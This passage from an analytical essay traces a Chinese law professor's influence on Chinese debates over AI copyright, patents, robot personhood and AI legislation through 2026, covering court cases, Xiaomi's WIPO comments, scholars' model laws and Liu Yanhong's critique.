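Ownership also raises the question of who is liable if an AI-generated picture copies someone else's. In a case about the Japanese character Ultraman, the Guangzhou Internet Court held the AI provider directly liable for infringing images generated from users' prompts. Wu's textbook, as Zhang Jinping cites it, supports the rule that an unauthorised adaptation can have its own copyright in China. A user might therefore own rights in an Ultraman picture while the provider pays for the infringement. Zhang Jinping fears that some users would exploit this by generating thousands of images, spreading them online and suing whoever reused them.

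### Inventions

Patents raise the same questions of who made something and who owns it. Wu and two co-authors took up the subject in a 2018 article, which Zhang Yang's *论人工智能发明可专利性的法律标准* (2020) credits with raising the question of what standard an AI invention must meet to be patented. Wu returned to the subject in 2019 in *人工智能生成发明的专利法之问* ("Patent-law questions about inventions generated by AI"). His general view of robots implies that a machine can be neither the inventor nor the patent owner. Chinese patent law already separates those two roles. The inventor is whoever contributed creatively to the invention's substantive features, but an employer normally owns what its staff invent as part of their jobs. An engineer who sets a problem for an AI system and recognises the useful answer could therefore be the inventor, and the engineer's company the owner. It is harder to apply these rules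 when no human made a creative contribution. Patent offices in Britain, Europe and the United States refused applications that named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of a drinks container and a signalling light, while South Africa granted a patent in July 2021. Xiaomi's *WIPO 意见反馈问题整理*, a submission to the World Intellectual Property Organization, associates independent machine invention with strong AI and treats today's robots as tools. Treating them as tools avoids the problem only while a human can still show a creative contribution.

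## His influence on Chinese scholars, companies and lawmakers, and its limits

Wu began writing about AI in the same year as many other Chinese academics, so his effect on the debate is hard to isolate. In *人文社科领域人工智能研究论文及基金项目分析*, a survey of AI research in the humanities and social sciences, Wuhan University Library (2021) counted 6,188 articles in leading Chinese journals since 2017, with rapid growth after the State Council released its AI plan that July. When a field grows this quickly, an early article by a famous professor can be cited often without changing anyone's mind. Liu Yanhong suspected that some authors took up AI to gain citations. The ideas that later authors cite Wu for are therefore better evidence of his influence than the number of citations.

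The librarians also selected 35 Chinese papers from 2020 and 2021, using journal quality and citation data. None is by Wu, although his article on copyright in AI works came out in 2020. This is only weak evidence against his influence, because the list is incomplete and only two of the 35 papers are clearly about law.

### What other scholars take from Wu

Sun Zhanli cites the 2017 article for a whole programme. In Sun's summary, Wu makes safety the core value of the law, gives ethics the leading role in the wider system of social norms, and relies on technology and law together to control risk. Wu also proposes a national development strategy as soon as possible, then an ethics charter for robots, and a dedicated robot law when the time is right. The programme fills two gaps in his 2012 scheme, where he neither ranked safety above other aims nor said whether ethical rules or legislation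 should come first.

Most of the other authors who cite Wu draw on narrower parts of his work. Feng Jie and Shi take up his view of robot personhood, Li Yu the statutory licence, and Zhang Jinping the distinction between conception and execution. Zhang Yang cites him on patents but was a postdoctoral researcher at Wu's university when the article came out, so that citation is weaker evidence of Wu's influence beyond his own circle.

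These citations show that other scholars think they should address Wu's position, but not that he persuaded them. Shi and Li Yu cite him mainly to disagree.

Sun's discussion of robot personhood also changes Wu's position in citing it. Sun sorts the debate into ten positions and assigns Wu alone to one of them, the "control" view. Sun bases this on one sentence in the 2017 article, where Wu writes that robots controlled by natural persons, or by collections of natural persons, do not yet qualify for independent status. Sun infers that a robot outside such control might qualify.

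Wu's statement about controlled robots leaves open the status of uncontrolled ones, so it doesn't follow that those could gain legal status. Most of his other premises count against that inference, whoever controls the robot, though the word "yet" could suggest it. Sun nevertheless expects three theories to settle the question in turn: first that robots are tools, then control, and finally fictional personhood. A reader who knows Wu only through Sun could easily think that Wu had described a way for robots to gain legal status.

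Works that agree with Wu are much more common than works that cite him, but agreement is poor evidence of influence. *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应*, an article in the social science journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, also concludes that AI is a product and not a civil subject. Its proposals on compensation are more detailed than any of Wu's described so far. Designers as well as producers would be liable without fault, and the defendant would bear the burden of proof on design defects.

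China's patent office also reached a conclusion compatible with Wu's. According to SOFTIC, a Japanese software information centre, the office's draft guidelines of December 2024 required every inventor to be a natural person. Someone who contributes creatively to an AI-assisted invention can be named as its inventor, but an AI that invents something by itself cannot. Several patent offices abroad had already rejected the AI system DABUS as an inventor, independently of Wu.

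### A sentence in Xiaomi's comments

The best evidence that a company used Wu's work is in Xiaomi's comments for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). They contain a sentence about robots controlled by civil subjects that closely matches a sentence Sun quotes from Wu. Both sentences begin with the same four characters and end with the same 23. In between, Wu wrote 自然人集合体 ("collections of natural persons") and Xiaomi wrote 法人等 ("legal persons and other").

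Someone almost certainly copied the wording, since two lawyers could easily reach this conclusion independently but would hardly use the same 23 characters. Xiaomi names no source, and the copying may have been indirect. Its comments cite the Tencent ruling as the latest case, so they date from at least two years after Wu's article. By then Wu had also written about patents for AI inventions, the subject of this part of Xiaomi's document, and he or another author could have repeated the sentence.

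Xiaomi's small change to Wu's phrase improves the argument, because "legal persons" covers foundations, which fit awkwardly under his wording. The match shows that whoever drafted the document found Wu's formula useful, but it is weak evidence of Xiaomi's policy, because the document reads like an internal working draft. Several answers begin with "personally, I think", and it ends with a request for colleagues to add to the plan.

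The drafters also argued on practical grounds that humans should remain responsible. If people label pictures of dogs as cats and train a program on them, the program will call dogs cats. If the program had legal personality, people could train it to do whatever they liked and then leave it with the liability. The drafters added that being named as an inventor is an honour, which means nothing to a program because it has no sense of honour.

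Companies also had a commercial reason to agree with Wu. A company that invests in AI would rather own the output itself than have the machine own it, and Xiaomi's draft discusses a model of ownership that protects investors. Baidu, which provides AI technology, commented on the same WIPO consultation and suggested asking whether such providers should own the resulting patents and copyrights. Companies could therefore have reached Wu's conclusion on personhood without reading him, so the borrowed sentence is better evidence that his wording spread than that he changed what a company wanted.

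### Access to lawmakers

Wu's Politburo lecture and drafting work gave him unusual access to Chinese lawmakers, but both predate his work on AI. They make it plausible that officials would listen to him about AI, though they don't show that officials adopted his advice.

There is little sign in the statutes that Wu influenced lawmakers. His standing is highest in copyright, but the 2020 amendment of the Copyright Law added no rule on AI output. The Civil Code has no liability rule for robots either.

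China has regulated AI in almost exactly the order that Wu recommended, but this doesn't show that he influenced officials. The State Council released a national plan in 2017, a government expert committee issued ethical norms for AI in 2021, and rules on ethics review for science and technology took effect in December 2023. A general AI law has yet to follow. The State Council's plan came out before Wu's article and already set targets of initial ethical norms in some areas by 2020 and a first system of AI laws by 2025, so officials could have been carrying out that plan without any help from Wu.

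### The two model laws

Academics have also drafted complete AI laws for the legislature to consider. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led by Zhou Hui, released a model law in August 2023 and later revised it. In March 2024 a group from several universities and research institutes, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published a scholars' draft, which, like the model law, has no legal force.

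Both drafts are compatible with Wu's view of AI's legal status. They place duties on those who develop, provide or use AI and do not make the AI a legal subject, so a victim would still need a human or company to sue. As with the patent guidelines, this was already the ordinary legal position, so Wu's influence is not needed to explain it.

The Academy's draft is more definite than Wu about prevention. It would require a permit for AI on a "negative list" of riskier uses, so a regulator could check a product before it reaches the public. The scholars' draft reserves stricter duties for what it calls critical AI. Both drafts include a way to sort AI systems, which Wu's 2012 principles lacked.

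The scholars' draft treats some AI training on copyrighted works as fair use. Wu proposed fair use with compensation for copyright owners in the same year, so the similarity doesn't show who influenced whom.

The clearest difference is over the law's purpose. Wu put safety at the centre in 2017. Zhang Linghan's *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024), published in the same journal as Wu's article, argues that the law should aim to promote development, starting with general provisions and gradually adding more detailed institutions. A forum by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024), *人工智能法:必要性与可行性*, opens by giving safety and development equal weight. The journal's editors wrote that the model drafts had helped make support for an AI law the mainstream academic view, but that its aims, structure and specific rules remained in dispute.

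### Liu Yanhong's objection

Liu Yanhong, a criminal law scholar at Southeast University, thought in 2019 that much of this debate should never have started. Liu does not name Wu in the text or the notes, but some of the criticism applies to him.

Liu complains first that lawyers call ordinary automation AI. The lawyers' examples include theft from cash machines, which China has had since 1987, and the industrial robot that killed a worker at a Volkswagen factory in Germany in 2015. Liu thinks a machine has to make its own choices to count as AI, and neither a cash machine nor that robot does.

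More seriously, Liu charges that scholars invent problems and then answer them with policy advice. Liu wants them to use legal doctrine instead, which means working out answers from existing rules while keeping those rules consistent with one another. Robot personhood doesn't meet this standard because nobody can say which robots would qualify, which rights they would hold or how they would pay damages. Insurance doesn't solve the problem of damages, since the money still comes from humans.

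This barely weakens Wu's view of personhood. He reached the same conclusion by comparing robots with the kinds of legal subject the law already recognises. The premise about heart and spirit is harder to defend as doctrine.

Liu and Wu disagree directly about copyright. Liu holds that a program assembles text from algorithms and templates without intellectual creation, so the output is not a work and there is nothing to discuss. Wu holds that people and machines create it together. By the time Liu's article came out, the Feilin law firm had already sued Baidu, and more such cases followed. The question is a real one because judges have to decide whether the output is a work before they can decide who wins. But Liu is right about method, since the courts applied the existing test of originality and needed no new statute.

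Liu's criticism is strongest against Wu's proposal for a dedicated robot law. Liu writes that not even the wisest emperors of the Qin and Han would have wasted ink on drunk driving. Rules for a strong AI that may never exist would also be wasted, Liu argues, and if such an AI did exist and was superior to us, it would have no reason to obey them. This seems right about rules addressed to conscious machines, but it is much less persuasive about rules for the companies that make and use today's robots.

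Wu proposed the robot law only for when the time was right, and a legislature could want one without believing in strong AI. Liu thinks existing doctrine can cope by working out how new technology changes people's duties of care. But the customer whom the robot waiter injured can't get compensation for a breach of duty, because no one was at fault. Only a statute can fill that gap, and someone has to propose it, though Liu distrusts scholarship that does so.

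### Where Chinese legislation stood in 2026

By June 2026 China had committed to more research on AI legislation and was due to start drafting it, according to *中國人工智能立法*, an article in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* (2026). The rules in force were still scattered, and Wang Yi (2026) says in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* that they leave some matters unregulated and regulate others twice. Wang wants a dedicated law whose main purpose is to build trust, arguing that this would reconcile safety, efficiency and innovation.

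The article in *Twenty-First Century* is more sceptical of making danger the starting point for AI law. It argues that "risk anxiety" leads people to treat very different systems as one thing and to demand early, strict and comprehensive control. It says a better law would match a system's capabilities and intelligence to the task. Wu's programme is clearly open to this criticism because it has safety at its core. He is less open to it than someone who wants strict rules for everything now, because he is willing to wait for the right time to legislate.

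An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, put AI into a national statute. Its AI provision commits the state to improving ethical norms, strengthening risk monitoring, and supporting research and computing infrastructure. The provision is close to the preventive half of Wu's programme but does not cover compensation or ownership.

The legislature still has to decide who pays when a robot causes harm without anyone's fault, and whether developers owe money to the people whose works they train on. In copyright, Wan and Li were still arguing in 2026 about output that a person creates with prompts alone. Robot personhood is further from becoming law, although the later defence of fictional personhood shows that some academics still support it.
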